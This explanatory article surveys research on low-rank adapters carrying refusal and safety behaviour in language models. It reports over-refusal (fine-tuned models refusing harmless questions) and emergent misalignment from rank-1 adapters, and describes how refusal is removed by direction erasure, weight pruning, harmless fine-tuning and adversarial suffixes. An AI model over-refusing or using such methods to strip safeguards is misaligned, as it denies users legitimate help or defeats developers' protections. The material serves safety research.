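# How much safety behaviour a low-rank adapter can reliably carry

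## Low-rank adapters and the ways they can carry safety

A low-rank adapter (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) is a small set of trained numbers that developers add to a language model to change its behaviour without changing the model's own numbers. Developers use adapters to turn a general model into a coding assistant or a medical question-answerer, and researchers have more recently used them to make models refuse harmful requests. Safety is the more demanding use because some people will deliberately look for requests that make the adapter fail. A failure rate of one in twenty is therefore a more serious problem for a safety adapter than for a coding adapter, which would still be useful.

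### Fine-tuning and the adapter formula

A language model produces text through matrix multiplications, and the entries of those matrices are its weights. Pretraining sets the weights using a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples (for safety, typically harmful requests paired with refusals). Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each new use requires another model as large as the original. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report that one copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred copies would take up about 35 terabytes. They instead left the original weights unchanged and trained small additions to some of the matrices. The additions for each use took up 35 megabytes, so a hundred sets plus the one shared model would take up about 354 gigabytes.

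For a single weight matrix, the addition has this form:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the matrix in the base model, the model to which the adapter is added and which stays frozen during training. W has d rows and k columns. W' is the matrix the adapted model in effect uses. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and together they hold all the trained numbers. The rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the update, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune the training settings when a developer tries a different rank. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model.

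In a rank-1 adapter (r = 1), A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying the layer's input by A gives one number, which measures how far the input points in a particular direction. B then adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output, scaled by that number. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such pairs, however much data it is trained on.

A low-rank adapter trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning does. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with seven or eight billion weights, holds about 16.8 million numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. An adapter trains r(d + k) numbers, which is 8,192 at rank 1 and 131,072 at rank 16, still under one percent of the matrix. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) gives a whole-model example in which a rank-1 adapter on every linear layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights,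 trains 1.15 million numbers.

Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task changes its weights along only a few directions. On GPT-3, they found that an adapter of rank one or two could be enough for weight matrices whose full rank was 12,288. Their GPT-3 tasks, which included summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, were unrelated to safety. Refusal may need just as few directions, since a single direction in a model's internal activations can influence whether it refuses, but that needs separate evidence.

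### Where an adapter sits and how it runs

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain two main blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, using four matrices called the query, key, value and output projections. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each position separately. In many recent models, it has three matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. A developer can put an adapter on any subset of these seven matrices.

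Papers differ considerably in how they apply LoRA. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP frozen, partly for simplicity. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, adapted only the MLP by default. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, adapted all seven matrices but reused the same A and B in every layer. A description such as "a rank-8 adapter" is therefore incomplete without a list of the adapted matrices and layers.

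An adapter can be attached to the base model or merged into it. An attached adapter stays in a separate file, and the software adds its contribution to the base model's output as the model runs. Developers publish these files without the base model, and anyone who has the same base model can load one when needed. To merge an adapter, a developer computes W' once and stores it in place of W. The formula is the same either way. Merging removes the extra computation at run time, while attaching makes it easy to swap adapters or give different users different ones. A developer who has kept A and B can undo a merge by subtracting the update.

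The strength of an attached adapter can also be adjusted while the model runs. If g is a number between 0 and 1, the software can compute W + g(α/r)BA and change g as it goes. *SafeRI* (2026) describes a safety adapter for models that handle images and text, in which a detector watches for an approaching unsafe answer and sets g to 0 or 1 at each token. *CLEAR* (2026) uses intermediate values of g, chosen from a first pass over the prompt with the adapter off. When g = 0, the model behaves exactly as the base model would, so using that setting for harmless requests avoids any loss of performance from the adapter. But if a mistaken detector or a configuration error holds g at 0 during a harmful request, the adapter provides no protection. A merged adapter can't be switched off in this way.

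### Three arrangements that share a name

Papers on "LoRA and safety" deal with three quite different arrangements, and a result about one of them often says little about the others.

In the most common arrangement, the base model has already learned to refuse harmful requests, and someone adds an adapter trained for a task such as coding or medicine. This adapter can weaken refusal even if its makers never considered safety and its training data is harmless. According to *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), training an adapter for a specialist domain leaves the combined model without refusal behaviour on harmful prompts. The paper compares this to a software supply-chain attack, in which a practitioner trusts a file from a careless or malicious third party. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how far harmless training weakens refusal in different models. They trained rank-8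 adapters on 5 to 200 harmless instructions and tested the results on 50 harmful requests. *CSULoRA* (2026) covers repairs that protect the safety stored in the base model rather than in the adapter. It lists methods that project, prune or merge the task adapter's update, and adds one that estimates which weight changes made the base model safe and corrects the adapter accordingly.

Safety can instead sit in the adapter itself. The base model answers too many harmful requests, and the adapter makes it refuse them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did this with reasoning models, which often become less safe when they are trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps. They trained an adapter on harmful requests paired with refusals. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, treat the adapter as a "plug-and-play" patch. Each time testers find new ways to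 extract harmful answers, developers train a further patch on the new examples. An adapter can also combine safety with another purpose. *You Snooze, You Lose*, for example, puts both specialist questions and refusals in the training data of a single adapter. The question of how much safety an adapter can carry arises only in this arrangement, because it is the only one in which safety depends on what A and B contain.

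The remaining arrangement uses an adapter to turn a language model into a classifier of harmful text. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) did this for phones and other small devices, with a separate path for classification so that the chat model's writing stayed unchanged. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) scores the text after every token as the model writes, using a rank-8 adapter on the MLP matrices in the upper half of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. With the alarm threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe responses in a calibration set, it detected 83.6% of unsafe ones. IBM offers a commercial version, Granite Guardian, a family of models and adapters that judge whether text meets given criteria, and restricts the models to yes-or-no scoring.

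A classifier of this kind does not change the chat model's willingness to write something harmful. The protection comes from the software that stops the output when the classifier raises an alarm. The 83.6% is therefore a recognition rate, not evidence that an adapter can teach a model to refuse at that rate. A system can also combine the arrangements. In *SafeRI*, a detector controls when a safety adapter is switched on, so a harmful answer can get through because the detector missed it or because the adapter failed to redirect it.

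### What "safety" covers, and how researchers measure it

Safety behaviour in its narrowest sense is refusing a direct request for something harmful. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested only this, using 310 policy-violating questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark and a second collection, BeaverTails, that spans 14 categories of harm. They left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request (as role-play, for instance) to get past a refusal, reasoning that stopping these usually takes defences beyond fine-tuning, such as filters. Mou and colleagues both trained and tested on jailbreaks, so "safe" covers more in their paper than in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's.

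A more ambitious goal is to make the model follow a detailed written policy. Pathmanathan and Huang trained a second network that takes in a set of policies, on subjects such as privacy or misinformation, and generates adapter weights to match. With every policy switched on, the share of safe answers from a 7-billion-weight reasoning model rose from 80.0% to 97.6%. Switching one policy off generally reduced the model's reasoning about that subject, but in some categories, such as violence, the answers stayed safe because the base model already refused such requests. Some of the safety measured with an adapter may therefore come from the base model, and finding out how much requires a comparison with the adapter removed.

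Honesty is also a large part of safety behaviour. An honest model avoids deceiving people about the world or about what it has done. Pairs of harmful requests and refusals don't directly teach this. The evidence on safety adapters is mostly about refusal, and it would be a mistake to infer honesty from a good refusal result without testing for it.

The standard measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or jailbreak prompts that get a harmful answer. On the WildJailbreak benchmark, the adapters of Mou and colleagues lowered this rate from 40.05% to 7.80% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 18.30% to 0.45% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.70% to 7.15% on Mistral 7B. The Qwen result is a relative reduction of about 80%, but nearly eight in a hundred attempts still worked.

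A low attack success rate is also easy to get, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests. In the same experiments, when Mou and colleagues fully fine-tuned the Llama model on safety data alone, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell to 0.05%, lower than the adapter's. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 54.48 to 9.34, and the researchers found by reading the outputs that models trained this way often refused benign instructions. The adapter kept the MMLU score at 53.49, which suggests that it preserved general ability but doesn't settle whether it over-refuses, since a model can do well on exam questions and still refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of safety classifiers,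 lists over-refusal as a separate measure, alongside jailbreak detection and performance on real chat traffic.

Comparing such numbers across papers takes care because each depends on the prompts and the judge, which is often a language model. Lee and colleagues point out that the refusal and compliance rates in their own paper do not add up to 100%, because they come from different prompts and judges. Sometimes the direction of a scale also needs checking. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's text defines the safety score as the share of answers judged harmful, which is apparently a slip, since their plots treat a higher score as safer.

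### Expression, generalisation and durability

"Does the safety adapter work?" is really three questions.

An adapter can express a safety behaviour if some choice of numbers in A and B, at a given rank and on given matrices, makes the model refuse what it should without spoiling its other behaviour. One successful training run is enough to show this. A failed run is weaker evidence, since the data or the training settings may be at fault. Expression also depends on the base model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found rank 1 sufficient on a 14-billion-weight reasoning model, but on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, their adapters gave no good balance between safety and usefulness.

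A safety behaviour generalises if it holds on inputs that were absent from training, such as a new subject, another language or an unfamiliar jailbreak. Mou and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they trained on one collection of jailbreaks and tested on others. However, they used fixed collections and leave open what happens when attackers adapt their prompts to the target model.

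Durability is whether refusals survive changes made after training, such as further fine-tuning, adding another adapter, reducing the adapter's strength, or merging the weights. As Lee and colleagues point out, refusing a tested prompt does not establish that the behaviour will survive changes to the prompt or to the weights.

An adapter can succeed in one of these respects and fail in another. The Llama adapter, for example, has a strong result on unfamiliar prompts, with an attack success rate of 0.45%. But if a server starts without loading the adapter file, users get the base model, whose rate is 18.30%, and tests run with the adapter loaded would not detect the problem. Another adapter might survive extensive further fine-tuning but still refuse only the phrasings it saw in training. The remedies also differ. A higher rank may help an adapter that cannot express the behaviour, and broader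 training data may help one that learned it too narrowly, but neither helps if the server doesn't load the file.

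## Judging whether a safety behaviour fits in an adapter

### How much an adapter can store

An adapter has a fixed number of parameters, so it can store only so much information, and a developer might worry that a small one has no room for safety behaviour. Tan and colleagues measured this limit in bits, where one bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ordinary text makes the limit hard to measure, because a model may get better at predicting a training sentence either by storing it or by getting better at English in general. They therefore trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so an adapter can get better at predicting a sequence only by storing something about it.

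Each sequence had 64 tokens from a list of 2,048. Picking one item from 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a whole sequence carries 704. If the adapted model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), a compression program that relies on the model's predictions can write x in −log₂ p(x) bits. The saving is the amount stored:

m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

The total number of stored bits is the sum of m(x) over the training set. The researchers tried training sets of several sizes and took the largest total as the adapter's capacity. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences that were not in the training data. The saving on these was under a quarter of a bit per sequence, so the stored bits were specific to the training sequences.

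The study's most thorough measurements used a model with 2.2 million weights, which was small enough to train for 256,000 steps. Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained number. Low-rank adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits. Rank 16 stored the most, rank 1 stored 2.4, and the 2.0 came from an adapter on the attention matrices alone. An adapter therefore stores somewhat less per trained number than full fine-tuning does, but it holds less in total mainly because it has far fewer trained numbers.

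Even so, the totals are large. Tan and colleagues trained the rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B on 6,400 random sequences, which contained about 4.5 million bits. The adapter's 1.15 million parameters stored 51% of those bits, about 2.3 million in total or 2.0 per parameter. The total was still rising when training stopped after 16,000 steps, so the true capacity is higher.

Storage capacity will seldom limit plain refusal. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and wants the model to refuse some and answer the rest. Even if no rule connected the decisions, recording them would take one bit per prompt, or 10,000 bits in total, which is less than half a percent of what the rank-1 adapter can hold. Harmful requests also have a lot in common, so the requirement is lower still, and the wording of the refusals adds little because the model can reuse the same few sentences.

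Ordinary fine-tuning seems to use very little of an adapter's capacity. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. Accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to between 93.5% and 96%, and the adapter held only about 193 bits specific to the training examples.

Spare capacity doesn't show that refusal will generalise, and it can hide a failure to do so. An adapter with 2.3 million bits of capacity could memorise the right decision for each of the 10,000 prompts without learning anything about harm. It would then score perfectly on the training set but fail when someone reworded a request. Fine-tuning does store arbitrary facts this way. When the researchers planted random two-digit codes in the training data, the adapter kept 92% of the bits in them. A capacity figure measures how much an adapter can store about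 inputs it has seen, so it doesn't show whether the adapter will refuse new harmful requests from an attacker.

### How much of the adapter a behaviour needs

Capacity is an upper limit. To find out how much of an adapter a behaviour really uses, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, started with trained adapters and compressed them until the behaviour went away. They stored each number with fewer bits and, below one bit per number, dropped whole directions. They then loaded each compressed file back into the frozen base model and measured its loss (prediction error) on examples held out from training. The share of the improvement that survives is

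Retain(r) = (L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L_raw)

Here L₀ is the loss of the base model, L_raw is the loss with the original adapter, and L_r is the loss with that adapter compressed to r bits for each of its original numbers. The behavioural rate is the smallest r that keeps at least 90% of the original adapter's improvement over the base model. It depends on the compression method, so a better method might give a lower rate.

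The rate depended heavily on the base model. With the same mathematics data, an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits per number, while one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative, needed 1.03. The ranking of tasks by rate could also change. Labelling items in financial reports needed the lowest rate of three tasks on six of the seven base models, but on Qwen2.5-7B mathematics needed less. David and colleagues compare the adapter to a message that has to supply only what its receiver doesn't already know. They also tried to predict the rate from the data and the base model before training. One statistic ranked tasks well on two models but failed on the others. A developer who reuses a safety adapter's training data with a new base model should therefore expect to measure the rate again.

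They also warn against judging a compressed adapter by how closely its weights match the original's. On Mistral-7B, one compression method gave a relative weight error of 0.54 but kept only 3% of the improvement on grade-school mathematics problems. A simpler method gave a slightly higher error, 0.56, and kept 86% of the improvement.

This happens because some changes to the weights affect behaviour much more than others. If compression changes the weights by e, the usual weight error is ‖e‖², which counts every direction equally. The effect on behaviour is closer to ½eᵀHe, where H measures how sharply the model's performance responds to a change in each direction. A small error in a sensitive direction can therefore ruin the behaviour, even when a large error in an insensitive direction would be harmless. The first method had lowered its weight error partly by deleting important rows of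 numbers that looked unimportant.

An adapter's largest parts aren't necessarily useful, either. David and colleagues deliberately trained adapters on mathematics questions paired with explanations from other questions, which cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the same adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%, above the base model's. Much of the damage lay in the adapter's strongest directions, which heavy compression happened to weaken.

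The main experiments were on tasks such as mathematics and financial labelling, so they don't give a rate for refusal. The 90% threshold would also be loose for safety. If a compressed copy of Mou and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B adapter kept 90% of the reduction in attack success on WildJailbreak, it would let through about 11% of attacks instead of 7.8%, or roughly 40% more. Anyone who compresses a safety adapter should define the threshold as an attack success rate and measure it on the compressed file.

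### How many directions refusal uses

An adapter with plenty of storage could still fail if refusal needed more directions than its rank allows. The best-known evidence that refusal needs very few comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied the residual stream, the list of numbers that each token position carries from layer to layer and to which every attention and MLP block adds its output. For each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, they averaged these numbers over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages at each layer and token position is a candidate refusal direction, and they picked the candidate that worked best.

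Erasing this direction throughout the model made it answer harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues also made the erasure permanent by editing the weights. If r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the edit to each matrix that writes to the residual stream is

W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

This edit has exactly the form of a rank-1 adapter, with B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of a standard set of harmful requests. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6% with it.

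*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also linked refusal to a small number of directions. Wei and colleagues identified the output directions that mattered most when Llama 2 chat models refused harmful requests, and those that mattered most when the models followed ordinary instructions. They then removed safety directions after taking out any overlap with the ordinary ones. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, about 2.5%, was enough to break refusal while leaving general ability mostly intact. In one setting, the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests, and its average score on six general tests stayed at 0.58. This separation was essential, because removing only the most important safety direction without it lowered the general score to 0.38.

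Both results are about breaking refusal, so they don't establish the rank needed to build it. Disabling one component can be enough to stop a behaviour that depends on many.

Later work has also found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by trial and correction instead of averaging. They adjusted a candidate until erasing it produced harmful answers, adding it produced refusals, and erasing it left harmless answers alone. They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone here is the set of all combinations

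λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ zero or positive (and at least one positive)

where the b's are N directions at right angles to one another. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and directions sampled from inside a cone controlled refusal too. The control was weaker in the larger cones, especially in small models.

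Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one refusal direction often weakened another in later layers, even when the two were orthogonal. They then searched for directions that did not affect each other at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these together broke refusal more often than erasing the 2024 direction did.

In some newer reasoning models, one direction is not enough. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested the Qwen3 family. Erasing the 2024 direction gave an attack success rate of 80% on the model with 1.7 billion weights, but only 7% on the 8-billion model. On the 8-billion model, erasing three directions from a different extraction method raised the rate to 62%, and erasing five raised it to 73%. On the 14-billion model, erasing five gave only 19%. The extra directions were much less useful for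 causing refusal. Adding the second one worked on some sentences but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the third and fourth had little effect. Winninger leaves open whether this reflects the models or a mistake in the method.

A five-dimensional cone does not require a rank-5 adapter, because any direction inside the cone can produce refusal and the adapter has to push along only one. Rank also applies to each matrix separately, so a rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices in each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 196 pairs of reading and writing directions.

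Extra directions may matter more for resisting attacks. Wollschläger and colleagues trained strings of tokens that suppressed one of their independent refusal directions when appended to harmful prompts. With these strings, the models gave harmful answers 36% of the time. If an adapter relied on a single direction, an attacker would presumably only have to suppress that one, though these experiments tested the models' own refusals rather than a safety adapter.

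### Producing refusal and aiming it

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm, such as when a request is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

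Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The responses differed mainly in style. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the directions from safety datasets produced talk of harm and illegality. At the strengths for which Joad and colleagues give full results, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which would hide some differences. But the researchers report the same trade-off at lower strengths.

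Erasing directions gave less uniform results. On Qwen 7B, it turned between 0.9% and 73.5% of refused harmful prompts into answers, depending on the direction. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 87.1% into answers, more than any single one did. They explain this by a shared core of internal features that all refusals use, plus features for particular styles and subjects.

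A safety adapter has to produce refusals and limit them to the right requests. These results show that producing a refusal is easy, since many different directions do it. But adding a fixed direction can't select which requests to refuse, because it pushes the model the same way on every prompt. Joad and colleagues built their test so that the unmodified models made the right choice on exactly half the prompts, and after steering the models were still right on close to half with each of the 11 directions.

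An adapter can do better because its push depends on the input. If A in a rank-1 adapter detected harmfulness and B wrote along a refusal direction, the adapter would push more strongly towards refusal for more harmful requests. Some evidence suggests that models have both directions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing.

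The two directions came from different token positions, so the frozen attention blocks would have to carry the harmfulness signal to the position where the model starts its answer. No study here shows that a trained safety adapter works this way, but it would explain how a very low rank could be enough for plain refusal. It would also explain why the result could vary between base models, since A has no useful signal to detect if the base model represents harmfulness poorly.

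### Detailed policies and honesty

On this account, a behaviour is simple for an adapter when the base model already makes the necessary distinction and can produce the right response, so the adapter only has to connect the two. Plain refusal is often simple in this sense. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that models refuse many harmful requests even before chat training. A behaviour is complex when the adapter must supply the distinctions itself, or when the right response differs from case to case.

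A detailed policy may be complex in both ways. It might allow the model to explain how a poison affects the body, forbid it from giving doses, and make an exception for someone asking about an accidental exposure. A 10,000-word policy has roughly 60,000 characters, or 480,000 bits uncompressed, so storing it would take up only about a fifth of the rank-1 adapter's measured capacity. Applying the policy is harder, because the model has to detect each condition in the prompt and combine them correctly.

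Pathmanathan and Huang's work on generated adapters provides the closest evidence on policies, but they switched whole subjects on and off, which is a much coarser test than whether a model respects an exception inside a policy. David and colleagues found that the behavioural rate rose as the training data became more varied, at least in mathematics. This suggests that a policy with many unlike cases will need more adapter capacity than a uniform one, but it doesn't show what rank is needed.

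Before training, a developer can roughly estimate whether a safety behaviour will fit in an adapter by putting the policy in the base model's prompt and testing the model on difficult cases. If the model applies the policy correctly, it can already make the necessary distinctions, and the adapter only has to make it do so by default. If it gets the cases wrong, a small adapter is unlikely to work.

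Honesty is harder to assess because the honest answer depends on what the model knows or has done, so there is no standard reply that an adapter could learn to trigger. Refusal and truthfulness seem to overlap somewhat inside models. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased the 2024 refusal direction from Gemma 2 9B, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 61.1 to 52.8. Erasing the direction they found themselves lowered it only to 56.7, so part of the larger drop was a side effect of an imprecise direction. A model could also do well on TruthfulQA while lying about whether it had run a test. None of these experiments trained an adapter to be honest, so they offer no basis for choosing a rank.

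### General conduct and the rank-1 misalignment dispute

There is good evidence that even a rank-1 adapter can change a model's character, at least for the worse. Character here means a consistent way of behaving across subjects.

The evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad data about one subject leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three such models, trained on medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside the training subject, with eight answers to each, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

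Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with rank-1 adapters trained on bad medical advice. The adapters were on only nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a very small change for such a broad effect. Erasing a direction found in one misaligned model reduced misalignment in others, including models with different training data and higher-rank adapters. However, a minimal rank-1 adapter had learned a direction almost unrelated to that one, with a cosine similarity of 0.04, so quite different directions can lead to similar behaviour, as with refusal.

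In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) dispute how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in turn on risky and safe answers to the same financial questions, using a rank-1 adapter in some runs and a rank-32 adapter on all the target matrices in others. After each stage, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers. Misalignment appeared at both ranks, so they reproduced the basic effect.

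At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and with the rank-1 adapter the model stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. Then the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further risky advice misaligned the model again. They also looked for the sudden turn in the adapter's weights that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They found one early in training, but it did not match the change in behaviour, and later phases showed only irregular swings. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about internal signs. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, they propose using a representation of general misalignment for monitoring.

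The dispute is mainly about how long the change lasts and whether anything inside the model reliably indicates it. Both sides produced broad misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, so low rank alone does not limit an adapter to narrow behaviour.

These results don't show that a rank-1 adapter can carry good character. Misaligned answers a third of the time are a striking failure, but a safety adapter would be useless if it worked only that often. The recoveries are also weak evidence, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct behaved well before the experiment, and training on safe advice could restore its conduct by cancelling the adapter's earlier changes. A fairer test would start with a base model that behaves badly.

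An adapter can also carry a trait that depends on an irrelevant detail of the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained an adapter for a second model on the numbers alone, and the second model sometimes picked up the preference. In one set of runs, they trained and tested the second model with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The second model named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with a rank-8 adapter, but in only 17.9% at rank 256. The rank-8 version named wolves in just 0.9% of its answers when the system prompt used in testing introduced it as Qwen instead.

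For the animals whose preference transferred, it was generally strongest at a middle rank and vanished with full fine-tuning. The preference peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Nief and colleagues studied a trait acquired accidentally from unrelated data, so a developer who trains on direct examples of good conduct may get a more robust one. Still, a higher rank did not reliably strengthen the trait, and a test under one system prompt would have been completely misleading about the model's behaviour under another.

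Tests of refusal can miss changes in general conduct. Rao and colleagues also ran their misaligned models on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The models had become worse at answering ordinary questions safely, but their responses to openly harmful requests had hardly changed. A developer who wants an adapter to carry good conduct as well as refusal therefore has to test it on harmless questions where a bad answer could hurt someone, such as how to invest savings or treat a fever.

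## Training a refusal adapter and choosing its rank

### Refusal data and the safety tax

To train a refusal adapter, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts A and B until the model is likely to produce those refusals. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DirectRefusal, a dataset of such pairs for reasoning models. Every answer opens with the thought "I should not answer this question!" and then refuses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also trained their adapters on DirectRefusal. Mou and colleagues used SafeEdit, whose training set has 4,050 harmful requests wrapped in 15 kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4 wrote the refusals, and a classifier screened them for unsafe content.

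Both datasets contain only requests that the model should refuse. A model that refused everything would fit them perfectly, so only the limits of the training method, or tests during training, can stop the model from refusing harmless requests too.

Huang and colleagues found that refusal training with full fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's reasoning ability. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples for five epochs (passes through the data). On 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. But the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5, which is below the 40.8 it scored before its reasoning training.

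Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, the tax is

J(θ₀) − J(θ), whenever this is positive

In this example, the tax is 30.9 points. Huang and colleagues also tried SafeChain, a dataset in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The tax fell to 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the requests. Training another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain lowered its score on a science test by 8 points and left its rate of harmful answers about the same.

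Some of this tax probably comes from models refusing harmless questions they could still answer. A standard coding test starts each of the model's answers with a line announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that line because it forced fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. Mou and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 9.34% on MMLU, far below the 25% or so that guessing would earn on four-option questions. Forgetting alone can't explain a score that low, but refusing to choose an option can. The model's coding score fell only from 68.6 to 66.3.

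Researchers have tried to lower the tax by changing the data or the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, a method that during safety training freezes the weights most important to reasoning. Training an adapter applies the same idea less selectively, since it freezes all the original weights.

### Supervised training and preference training

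The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning. For a request x and a refusal made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises

−Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

This pushes up the probability of each token of the refusal, given the request and the tokens before it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs both a good answer y⁺ and a bad answer y⁻ to each request. SafeEdit supplies an unsafe answer for every request, so Mou and colleagues could use it for both methods. DPO minimises

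−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for the refusal over the harmful answer grows beyond what it was at the start, and β sets how strongly training responds to that change. Once the change is large, the loss can't fall much further, so training slows down. The model can also lower the loss by making one particular harmful answer less likely, without making a refusal much more likely.

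Mou and colleagues compared the two methods using both adapters and full fine-tuning. They used about 4,000 jailbreak examples and, in some full fine-tuning runs, added 12,000 general examples to protect the model's other abilities. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and MT-Bench scores open-ended conversation out of 10. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Data | Attack success on WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
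|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.05% | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| Supervised, full | Safety only | 0.05% | 60.4 | 6.64 |
| Supervised, full | Safety and general | 16.25% | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| Supervised, adapter | Safety only | 7.80% | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| DPO, full | Safety only | 15.95% | 66.4 | 7.64 |
| DPO, full | Safety and general | 29.95% | 69.2 | 7.66 |
| DPO, adapter | Safety only | 29.40% | 71.6 | 7.71 |

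After supervised training with the adapter, the model solved five fewer problems on MATH-500, a one-point drop that is well within chance variation. After full fine-tuning it solved 54 fewer, but it stopped nearly every attack, which the adapter did not. Full fine-tuning with general data added did worse than the adapter on all three measures. Mou and colleagues did not report results for adapters trained on mixed data, so it is unclear whether adding some harmless examples would improve the adapter further.

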